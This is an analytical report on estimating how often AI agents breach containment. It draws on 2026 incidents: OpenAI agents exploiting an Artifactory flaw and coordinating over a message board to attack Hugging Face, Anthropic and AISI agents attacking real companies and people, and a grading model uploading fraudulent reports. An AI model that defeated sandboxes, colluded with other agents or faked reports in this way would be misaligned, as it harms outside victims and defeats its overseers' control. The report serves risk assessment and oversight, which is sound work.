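# Estimating AI containment failure rates from sparse incidents and near misses

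## What a containment failure is and what its rate measures

A containment failure occurs when an AI agent's action affects systems or people beyond those its operators had sanctioned. Between May and September 2026, several AI developers and one government institute disclosed such failures, many of them from tests of the agents' hacking skill. Nobody has settled how likely a failure is each time someone runs an agent. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, simulated incidents of this kind but could not check their simulated rates against a real-world frequency, because none exists. Estimating one requires deciding which events to count and what to divide the count by.

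### Agents, sandboxes and cybersecurity evaluations

An AI agent uses a language model to act in a loop. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes a system that observes its surroundings, forms a plan, calls a tool such as a command line or a web browser, records the result and repeats. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to stop.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The isolation is seldom total. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the company's sandboxes had no internet access but could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, which had internet access so that it could download them. Sandboxes can also leak information. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*,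 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a sandboxed agent that worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures against identification.

A cybersecurity evaluation measures how well an agent can attack computer systems. In the usual format, called capture-the-flag, evaluators invent a scenario, hide a piece of secret text (the "flag") on another machine, and ask the agent to break in and retrieve it by any method. Some evaluators build whole simulated networks, called cyber ranges. A technique that is legitimate against the simulated target is a crime against a real company, and a network connection doesn't indicate which one the agent has reached.

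Evaluators run these tests with some safeguards switched off. Developers normally ship their models with classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests and actions. Testing without the filters measures what the underlying model can do, which determines how strong the filters must be before release. For such tests, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, removed classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept each model's own safety training. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concedes that this practice is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. Any failure rate from these tests describes an unfiltered agent instructed to attack, so it is probably too high for the products the public uses. Anthropic later replayed its three main incidents and found that a released model's cyber classifiers would have blocked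 all of them.

### Three kinds of failure

The definition at the top of this section follows Bouke (2026), *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, who counts an escape when an action has an effect outside the sanctioned set. Bouke records a blocked attempt as a separate event, after which the run continues. Intent does not matter, so an agent that affects a real company while sincerely believing the company is part of the exercise has still caused a failure. The agent also does not have to break out of anything. The disclosed cases fall into three kinds, according to the route the agent took.

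- **Barrier defeat.** A working barrier stands in the way and the agent overcomes it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and went on to compromise parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- **Open path.** The operators believe a barrier exists, but a mistake has left a way through. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, while a misconfiguration at an outside evaluation firm had left the machines online.
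- **Overreach.** The operators permit internet access for the task and the agent uses it for something they never sanctioned. AISI had opened the internet so that agents could download tools, and some of them used it against real people and organisations.

This last case was a containment failure because the maintainer of a public software project was not in the sanctioned set. AISI's *Incident Report* states that it was "not a case of a model escaping", which is correct in that the model did not escape its sandbox.

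Raftari likewise separates escape by exploit from exposure by misconfiguration, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes misconfigured access from deliberately granted access. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and one organisation can have failures of more than one kind, so the classification should apply to the run, never to the company. OpenAI's technical account of the incident reports that on 13 May, weeks before the barrier defeat, an OpenAI agent with permitted web access used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file, which counts as overreach. The labels also don't settle who or what was to blame. The path was open in Anthropic's incidents under either of its accounts, but Anthropic first described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures, then revised this after a fuller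 analysis, concluding that the models had read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

Pooling the three kinds of failure gives a number with no clear meaning, because the rate of each depends on different factors. Bouke writes the chance of an escape at any step as *e = a × b*, where *a* is the attempt probability (the chance that the agent tries something out of scope) and *b* is the boundary yield (the chance that the attempt takes effect). In a barrier defeat, *b* depends on the agent's skill against a working defence. Where a path is open, *b* is close to 1, and most of the uncertainty is about a third factor, the chance that the operators left it open by mistake. In overreach, no network barrier blocks the agent, so the rate depends largely on *a* and on whether outsiders happen to refuse.

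Pooling failure rates from different types of runs is misleading because the result mostly reflects how many runs of each type are included. AISI found out-of-scope action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Anthropic's July review found 6 runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500. Counting all 16 runs as failures gives a pooled rate of one in 8,800, which describes neither organisation's tests. If AISI had done ten times as many runs with the same share of failures, the pooled rate would rise to about one in 1,340, although no agent or barrier had changed. The pooled rate also gives no guidance on remedies, since closing every misconfigured path would not reduce overreach.

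### Counts, exposure and two probability models

The simplest estimate of a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the amount of opportunity for failure. With *x* failures in *n* runs, the estimate is *x/n*.

A containment failure rate depends heavily on the unit of exposure chosen. Runs are convenient to count, but they vary in length. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a rate per run based on them would overstate the risk of a ten-minute task. Bouke audited 102 safety evaluations of agents and found 17 different units of attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time. Rates in different units can be compared only after conversion to a common unit.

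Two models connect a true rate to the counts it is likely to produce. The binomial model applies when each of *n* runs either fails or does not, every run has the same failure probability *p*, and no run influences another. The probability of exactly *x* failures is then

P(x) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

The bracket is the number of ways to choose which *x* runs fail, and the remaining terms are the probability of any one such pattern. The Poisson model applies when failures arrive at an average rate λ over a continuous exposure *t*, such as hours of operation:

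P(x) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^x / x!

When *n* is large and *p* is small, the two models agree almost exactly, with *np* in place of λt. Engineers have used such models for decades on equipment that rarely fails, and the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) sets out the methods for the US nuclear regulator.

If the true rate is 1 failure per 100,000 runs, the expected number of failures in 100,000 runs is one. The Poisson formula gives a 37% chance of no failures, 37% of exactly one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more. Developers with identical agents and barriers could therefore report anywhere from zero to three failures by luck alone.

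A confidence interval expresses only this chance variation. A 95% interval is computed by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the whole data collection. Ozer and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs under weak controls and got an external-incident rate of 2.50%, with an interval from 2.40% to 2.60%. The interval is narrow, but every input to the simulation was an assumption, and they state that the interval does not measure whether the model is right. An interval around a real count likewise does not account for unnoticed failures or an error in the number of runs.

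The other common approach, Bayesian estimation, starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible rate before seeing the data. The evaluator multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed data under that rate, then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior. Suppose an evaluator thinks the true rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, with even odds, and then observes 10,000 runs without a failure. The chance of seeing no failures is 37% under the higher rate and 99% under the lower, so the posterior probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 27%. For a more pessimistic colleague who started at 90%, it falls only to 77%. They still disagree because, with so little data, the posterior depends heavily on the prior.

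### From one run to many

A small probability per run can become a large one over many runs. If a run fails with probability *p*, it passes without failure with probability 1 − *p*. For *n* independent runs, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* equal to 1 in 100,000:

| Runs (n) | Expected failures (np) | Probability of at least one failure |
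|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If each of *n* independent runs has probability *p* of a containment failure, the chance of at least one failure is close to *np* while *np* is well below 1, and approaches 1 as *np* grows. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, an evaluator who ran 1,000 tests would have about a 99% chance of seeing no failure, but an operator who then ran the same agent a million times under the same conditions would almost certainly see at least one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) identifies this gap as a basic difficulty of model testing, since evaluations are many orders of magnitude smaller than deployment.

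The formula depends heavily on the runs being independent. OpenAI's agents were meant to work alone, but they used Artifactory as a message board to pass discoveries from run to run. Bouke points out that a shared environment or model can correlate outcomes even without such a channel. If we know only that each of *n* agents escapes with probability *p*, the chance of at least one escape lies between *p* and the smaller of 1 and *np*. For 100,000 runs at 1 in 100,000, that range is 0.001% to 100%. The common kind of correlation, in which runs tend to fail together, lowers the chance of at least one failure and makes failures cluster, but the expected number stays at *np*. A message board can also raise *p* for every agent that reads it. The figures in the table are best treated as a baseline for independent runs.

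### Whose probability

The probability per run is useful for comparing two barriers or two models. An evaluator deciding whether to start a test needs the probability per campaign. A campaign is a set of runs on one setup, such as the 122 runs in which AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges. For open paths, the campaign is arguably the more natural unit because a single misconfiguration affects every run in the environment. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's July disclosure involved attacks on the same company, whose name happened to match a fictional target's, so counting them as four independent failures would overstate the evidence.

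The probability per deployment covers all the runs customers give an agent in ordinary use. *n* is far larger than in testing, and *p* also differs because the filters are on and few customers ask for a cyberattack. Combining a *p* estimated from tests with a deployment-sized *n* gives an alarming figure that little evidence supports.

Regulators and insurers may care most about the probability of at least one failure per year across the industry. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per run, a campaign of 1,000 runs has a 1% chance of at least one failure, while fifty such campaigns in a year have a 39% chance between them. Nuclear regulators took a similar industry-wide view when they began analysing near-accidents in 1979. Their programme aimed to assess the risk from all operating plants over a period, not from individual plants, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident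 Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). An industry-wide figure can be sound and still be of little use to one laboratory deciding about one test.

None of these rates is yet a probability of serious harm. Ozer and colleagues place containment escape second in a chain of five stages and count an external incident only when all five occur.

### Near misses and precursors

Failures are few, so analysts also study near misses, which are events that could have become failures had a barrier, a person or chance not prevented it. The National Academy of Engineering volume gives the example of two aircraft that almost collide. On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI agent tried to get internet access through Artifactory to finish a blocked task, and the attempt failed. Whether an event like this counts as a near miss depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. The agent incidentally wrote a file to the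 service, and Bouke reads the episode as a blocked attempt on one channel and a partial escape on another.

A precursor is a near miss or a degraded condition with a score for the probability that it would have led to the full accident. It differs from a near miss in having this score and in not requiring a close call. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes periods when safety equipment was unavailable, even if nothing happened that required it, and sets its threshold at a one-in-a-million probability of damage to the reactor core. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant had several degraded conditions at once, which the NRC scored at one in a thousand or more. An AI example would be an evaluation machine mistakenly left online during a month of runs in which no agent noticed. There would be no near miss to report, because no agent came close to escaping, but the condition would still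 receive a score.

Fields define "precursor" and "incident" differently, so counts from different sources need to be checked for which definition they use. The National Academy of Engineering workshop defined precursors as events in the accident chain, while noting that some people also include changes in an organisation's culture. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and their own working definition includes near misses as well as harm. This report uses "incident" more narrowly to mean a containment failure as investigated and reported, which may cover several runs.

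## The incidents disclosed in 2026 and the number of runs behind them

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each published enough detail to count the runs in which an agent affected outside systems or people. Fewer of their disclosures give the total number of runs, and those totals are counts of different things. The table lists the main cases. Its Gemini and Meta rows come from Bouke's audit of incident reports, and its last row comes from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

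| Case | When it happened | Kind of failure | Failed runs | Exposure | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Barrier defeat | About 700 | "Tens of thousands" of agents | Security alert on 19 July, then a match with Hugging Face's own announcement |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | Open path | 6 | 141,006 runs | Search of old transcripts in July |
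| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Open path | 1 | 481 million transcripts | Preparation for an outside review in August |
| AISI cyber test | 25–28 July | Overreach | 10 | 122 runs | Alert about unusual network traffic |
| Google's Gemini | May | Open path | 3 intrusions | None given | Not stated |
| Meta's Muse Spark | July | Open path | Not stated | None given | Not stated |
| OpenAI's disclosures page, 19 cases | January to October | Mixed | Not stated | None given | Mostly months after the event |

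Nobody can compute a rate from the last three rows, however carefully they count the failures.

### Counting the failures

The Hugging Face break-in can count as one failure or as hundreds. On 8 July OpenAI started a batch of runs on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the episode at OpenAI's offices, using over a thousand transcripts shared by the company. They report that the batch launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. "Tens of thousands" could mean about 20,000 to 90,000, so between 0.8% and 3.5% of the agents joined the attack.

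The usual name for the incident also leaves out several related failures. According to OpenAI's technical account, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory by 26 May. From 26 June to 4 July, agents had administrator access to Artifactory. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. All three meet the definition of a containment failure and, with the borrowed credential of 13 May, raise OpenAI's total for the period from one to at least five.

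A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without naming OpenAI's agents as the cause. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, after finding that credentials the agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

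Anthropic went looking because of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic began searching its old cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in one run. It was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose infrastructure the agent then entered.
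- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets in one run and broke into one company's application.

The total is three incidents, six runs, or at least 17 affected systems, depending on what is counted. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts included a set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. In one of these runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic says the model did so after it was unable to abort its task, and Bouke notes that it tried to give up seven more times after the abort command failed. The total is now four incidents and seven runs.

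AISI's figures allow a breakdown by model, which no other disclosure in the table does. AISI catalogued 19 out-of-scope actions, of which 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It follows that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten failed runs:

| Model | Runs | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
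| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall figure of 8.2% therefore describes none of the models well. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would be worse, because several actions happened within the same run. AISI traces most of the 19 to one sustained line of activity by one agent.

OpenAI's later disclosures are harder to use because treating them all as containment failures would inflate the count. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first six cases under the company's new disclosure framework, and by 16 October the disclosure page listed 19. These are cases of misalignment, meaning that a model ignored instructions or did something its developer would not have wanted. Some are clearly containment failures. On 26 June, for example, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given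 it, and OpenAI discovered this in September. Others are doubtful, such as the 6 October case in which a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. That is serious misconduct, but it may have affected nobody outside OpenAI.

The page may also be incomplete. Nolan (2026) reported in September that outsiders had identified further sites the agents had reached (*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Disclosure is largely voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover these events.

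### Two exposures for the same incidents

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic's incidents now have several possible rates:

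| Failures | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs | 141,006 runs reviewed in July | 1 in 23,501 |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs reviewed in July | 1 in 47,002 |
| 7 runs | 9.2 million flagged transcripts | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 7 runs | 481 million transcripts searched | 1 in 69 million |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts searched | 1 in 120 million |

The lowest rate is about 2,600 times smaller than the rate of 1 in 47,002, even though three of the four incidents behind it are also counted in that higher rate. Chance variation in such small counts makes much less difference.

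Anthropic deliberately searched a wide range of transcripts, 481 million in total, for missed cases. They include many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, as well as transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. In most of these runs, presumably, nobody had asked the agent to attack anything. Transcripts are also a different unit from runs, because the wider search included logs from subagents, which are helpers that a main agent starts, so a single run can contribute several transcripts.

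Dividing by 481 million gives the share of transcripts Anthropic searched that contain a severe break-in, about 1 in 120 million. That figure would falsely reassure someone planning a cybersecurity test, who needs a different number. The 9.2 million flagged transcripts are not a good denominator either, because a web address in a transcript does not prove that the agent could reach the internet, and many agents with internet access had permission to use it.

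The July figure is closer to what a tester needs, but its total of 141,006 runs probably has errors in both directions. It counts runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Some of these may have had no working connection, which would make the rate too low. The search also left out the transcripts that contained the January incident, so the total is missing some runs with a working connection. Adding the January incident as a fourth and reporting four in 141,006 would be a mistake, because the January run was not included in that total.

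### The runs that were actually at risk

An open-path failure can happen only in a run with an open path, so the right exposure for Anthropic is the number of cybersecurity runs in which the prompt said there was no internet access but the machine had it. Anthropic did not give this number in its July report or in the summary of its later assessment. METR could determine it in its investigation, because its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

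The failure rate depends heavily on how many of the 141,006 runs had a live connection, which is unknown. If one in ten did, the six failures in July's review would come from about 14,100 runs, a rate of 1 in 2,350. If one in a hundred did, the rate would be 1 in 235. Both fractions are hypothetical, but nothing Anthropic published in July rules out either one.

The number of test environments that Anthropic or its partners set up, including the ones they sealed correctly, is also missing. Without it, nobody can estimate how often operators leave a path open by mistake. Anthropic also scanned recent internal evaluations for the same problem. It found no case in which an agent had broken through its sandbox, but it found "various sandboxing misconfigurations" that models had used, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. A count of these misconfigurations, with the number of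 sandboxes checked, would give a better estimate of how often such mistakes happen than the four incidents can.

An open connection is only part of what puts a run at risk. Agents seem to go out of bounds mostly when they cannot finish their task. Two of Anthropic's three July incidents began when an agent could not reach its intended target. In a number of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt wrongly led the agent to believe that the rules allowed no solution. Some agents, however, overstepped even with the instructions they needed.

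The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke turns this into a ratio. If agents discussed *D* different tasks, then 0.93*D* of the 198 unsolved tasks appeared on the board, and 0.07*D* of the 700 solved ones:

(0.93*D* / 198) ÷ (0.07*D* / 700) ≈ 47

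*D* cancels, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board. This suggests that a test suite with no broken or impossible tasks would have a much lower failure rate than ExploitGym. But the ratio is for tasks and concerns communication rather than break-ins, so an agent with an unsolved task was not necessarily 47 times as likely to attack Hugging Face.

The time agents spend reasoning also matters. OpenAI gave its agents different limits on how much reasoning they could do. Bouke estimates from the company's chart that participation in the message board was about zero at the three lowest limits and about 7% at the highest. Two batches with the same number of runs could therefore carry very different risks, and a total such as "tens of thousands of agents" doesn't show this difference.

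AISI's 122 runs are the best-defined exposure in the record. Internet access was open by design, so every run was at risk of overreach, and AISI reviewed them all. However, they all come from a single campaign over a few days.

### Failures that share a cause

The three best-documented disclosures cover about 717 failed runs, of which 700 came from OpenAI, ten from AISI and seven from Anthropic. OpenAI accounts for 98% of them, so an estimate that treated the runs as independent would mostly reflect one week at one company.

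The 700 were far from independent. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the message board. The next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data. After a second agent reproduced the method and shared it, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during this period, and over 90% of them quickly took part. The large number therefore mostly measures how readily agents joined an attack that was already under way. The record has very few events from which to estimate how often an agent would start one alone.

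Something similar happened on a smaller scale at AISI. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Some of the ten failed runs might not have failed without that help.

The failures of Anthropic's agents share a cause, even though the agents did not communicate with each other. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by one partner, the security firm Irregular, and involved the same kind of misconfiguration. Four of the seven runs also shared a target, the real company with the same name as a fictional one. After the first of these four runs, the other three add almost nothing to an estimate of how often evaluators choose a bad name. They could help estimate how often the model attacks once the name is bad, but that would also require the total number of times Anthropic ran the evaluation,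 which its July report does not include.

Bouke also lists the Gemini and Muse Spark incidents as Irregular evaluations, which, with Anthropic's four, makes six of the 12 evaluation incidents in the audit. The disclosures from Google, Meta and Anthropic are therefore closer to three customers reporting trouble with one supplier than to three separate confirmations that open-path failures are common. The cases are not identical, since Bouke attributes the Meta incident partly to a reported misconfiguration and the Gemini incident partly to an exposed credential. Still, they provide little evidence of how often other suppliers' environments leak.

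Many of the failed runs also involved the same model. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of AISI's ten and one of Anthropic's seven. If that model is unusually reckless, as Anthropic's later tests suggest, part of the record reflects its training and may not apply to its successors.

The disclosures also prompted one another, which affects their timing. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search, and the search for material to give METR led to the January case. In Bouke's audit, the events cluster between April and July 2026 and the disclosures between July and September. In one Australian case, an OpenAI agent reached a government statistics portal on 18 June, OpenAI detected it on 11 August, and the disclosure came on 24 September. Much of the sharp summer rise in monthly disclosures reflects when people started looking for incidents.

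### Bouke's audit of 22 incidents

Bouke made the broadest count of incidents, searching for reports published between January 2025 and 26 September 2026. The count includes only incidents with a primary source, such as a report by the developer or a government institute. Of the 22 that qualified, 12 came from evaluations, six came from internal tests, three began in training or evaluation environments and spread to public services, and only one happened in deployment. The cut-off excludes the four cases that OpenAI added in October.

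Bouke also coded what allowed each incident to have an effect. The figures below are tallied from Bouke's list of cases and add up to more than 22 because a case can have several causes.

| What let the action through | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Open outbound network access | 19 |
| Exposed or shared credential | 8 |
| Reported misconfiguration | 6 |
| Permissions on a live or editable resource | 6 |
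| Public hosting site, registry or wiki used as a channel | 5 |
| Test target confused with a real system | 4 |

The figure of 19 is less informative than it looks because it covers barrier defeats, open paths and overreach. Almost any agent that harms an outside organisation has to reach it over a network, so open access will appear in nearly every report of such harm.

The incidents also over-represent successful attempts. Twenty of the 22 had an effect outside the sanctioned scope. The other two were designed experiments whose effects stayed inside the sandbox, so they are not containment failures under the definition used here. People would seldom report an attempt that a barrier stopped. Bouke points out that the reports do not include the number of attempts that failed before one succeeded, so the audit cannot show how well barriers usually work.

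The single deployment case, an agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025, does not show that deployment is safer than testing. Evaluators keep transcripts and can search them months later, as Anthropic did. A customer may never find out that an agent strayed, or may have no reason to publish the incident. The audit also doesn't give the number of runs in either setting. If agents complete thousands of times as many runs in deployment as in evaluations, one incident against 12 would point to a much lower rate per run in deployment, but only if incidents in both settings were equally likely to be reported publicly.

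Six incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within the rules, but this is unclear from the reports for another nine, so the true number may be well above six. A second reader coded the same reports without seeing the first reader's answers, and the two agreed on this question only 55% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one reader inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". They agreed 86% of the time on whether several agents had worked together, which happened in seven incidents.

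METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses different rules and so would give a different total. It leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, whereas Bouke includes some designed experiments. It also includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously, which a search of public reports could not have found. METR relies mostly on public reporting and cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept private or failed to catch.

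## Estimating a rate from zero, one or a few failures

The three incidents that Anthropic found in 141,006 runs give an estimate of one incident per 47,002 runs, and AISI's 10 failed runs in 122 give a failure rate of 8.2%. Each estimate needs an interval to allow for chance. The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors is unreliable at counts this low, and for three incidents it gives a lower limit below zero.

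### Exact intervals

To build an exact interval, an analyst looks for the true rates at which the observed count would have been surprising. The upper limit is the rate at which a count of three or fewer would have had only a 2.5% chance. The lower limit is the rate at which a count of three or more would have had only a 2.5% chance. If *m* is the expected number of incidents in all 141,006 runs, the Poisson formula gives:

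Upper limit: e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025, so m = 8.77

Lower limit: 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.025, so m = 0.619

Dividing these by 141,006 gives rates of about 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 228,000. The true rate could be nearly three times the estimate or a fifth of it.

AISI's failures are too large a share of its runs for the Poisson approximation to work well. Solving the same two conditions with the binomial formula gives the Clopper-Pearson interval, which here runs from 4.0% to 14.6%. The Poisson interval would be 3.9% to 15.1%. Both methods are slightly cautious because counts are whole numbers, so an exact 95% interval usually contains the true rate a little more than 95% of the time.

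| Failures seen | Lower limit on expected failures | Upper limit | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 5.57 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 8.77 | 14 |
| 6 | 2.20 | 13.06 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 4.80 | 18.39 | 3.8 |

When failures are rare, the last column depends only on the number of failures. If a tester doubled the runs and still saw three incidents, both limits would halve, but the upper limit would still be 14 times the lower. AISI's 122 runs therefore give a more precise estimate, in relative terms, than Anthropic's 141,006, because they include more failures. Splitting the count by model loses some of that precision. Claude Mythos 5 failed in 9 of its 43 runs, and the interval for that model alone is 10% to 36%.

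### When the count is zero

With no failures, the lower limit is zero and only the upper limit matters. Setting the chance of *n* clean runs to 5% gives the highest rate that such a record leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n

This is the rule of three. After *n* clean runs, an evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

In AISI's test, five models had no failures in 44 runs between them. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6.8% for the group's failure rate, and the exact formula gives 6.6%. As a group, they look safer than Mythos 5, which failed in 21% of its runs. But if the 44 runs were split about evenly, each model had around nine, and nine runs without a failure rule out only rates above 28%. That isn't enough to show that any one of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

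A report of zero failures can't bound the failure rate unless it also gives the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers report such results and notes that "0%" may be a rounded figure. It also finds that developers count different things: one reported total was of repeated attempts at a single task, while another was of tasks that the model could attempt 30 times each. Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts at each of 10 dangerous tasks. If the 300 attempts were independent, the upper limit on its success rate would be 1% per attempt. If the model instead always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the evaluator has only 10 observations, and the model could succeed at up to 26% of such tasks.

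The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. On 22 July 2026, the day before Anthropic began its review, it knew of no containment failures in the runs it would search. An analyst who applied the rule of three that day would have put the rate below 1 in 47,000 with 95% confidence. The transcripts already contained six failed runs, a rate of 1 in 23,500.

### Six failed runs, three incidents or one cause

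Anthropic's record can be counted in three ways, and each gives a different interval.

| Count | What counts as one event | Estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Each failed run | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |
| 3 | Each incident | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,100 |
| 1 | The shared misconfiguration | 1 in 141,000 | 1 in 5.6 million to 1 in 25,300 |

The upper ends of the three intervals differ by a factor of 2.3, and the lower ends by a factor of 87. A cautious planning figure uses the upper end, so picking the wrong row changes it little. The argument that the rate cannot be tiny relies on the lower end, and is much weaker if all the failures had one cause.

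The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the shared supply chain, which supports counting a single cause. But the last row divides a fault in test environments by a number of runs. The denominator should be the number of environments, which has not been published.

For a rate per run, a better approach is to keep all six runs and widen the interval. In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its expected value, which here is about 6. If failures arrive in clusters, an analyst can estimate the variance by summing the squares of the cluster sizes. Anthropic's clusters had four runs, one run and one run, so the estimate is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18. This is three times the Poisson variance, an excess called overdispersion, so the six runs carry about as much information as two independent failures. By the same arithmetic, the roughly 700 OpenAI agents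 that joined the attack on Hugging Face carry as much information as one independent failure.

The beta-binomial model builds clustering in from the start. Instead of one failure probability for all runs, each group of runs has its own, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A group might be a test environment or a model. If the average probability is μ and a group has *m* runs, the number of failures in the group has

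variance = m μ (1 − μ) × [1 + (m − 1) ρ], where ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

The part before the bracket is the binomial variance. The correlation ρ measures how alike runs in the same group are, and even a small value matters when groups are large. With α = 0.001 and β = 100, the average rate is about 1 in 100,000 and ρ is about 0.01. A campaign of 1,000 runs still has 0.01 expected failures. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1.0%. Under the beta-binomial model it is 0.24%, but a campaign with any failures has about four on average.

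A clean campaign is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent clean runs would be. Suppose 141,000 clean runs came from 141 environments with 1,000 runs each, and that a misconfigured environment always produces a failure. The rule of three then applies to the environments, so up to 2.1% of them could be misconfigured.

AISI's results are also overdispersed. If every model had the same failure probability, the expected numbers of failed runs would have been 3.5 for Mythos 5, 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.6 for the other five models together, but the actual numbers were 9, 1 and 0. The variance between these groups is roughly seven times what the binomial model predicts, although three groups are too few to measure it well. For predicting an untested model's behaviour, the 122 runs therefore carry as much information as about 17 independent runs. One failure in 17 runs has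 an exact interval from 0.15% to 29%, so AISI's interval of 4.0% to 14.6% is much too narrow for that purpose.

### How much the prior matters

Analysts usually choose a gamma distribution as the prior on a Poisson rate λ, with density proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). Its mean is *a/b*, and it is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *b* runs. It is convenient because, after *x* failures in *t* runs, the posterior is another gamma distribution with *a + x* in place of *a* and *b + t* in place of *b*, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

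The Jeffreys prior sets *a* to one half and *b* to zero. Statisticians often use it when they have little prior knowledge, because the rule behind it gives the same answer whether they describe the failure process by its rate or by, say, the average number of runs between failures. For Anthropic's three incidents, the posterior mean is 3.5 / 141,006, or about 1 in 40,300. Given this prior, there is a 95% probability that the rate lies between 1 in 167,000 and 1 in 17,600. For AISI's runs, the binomial version of the prior gives a posterior mean of 10.5 / 123, or 8.5%.

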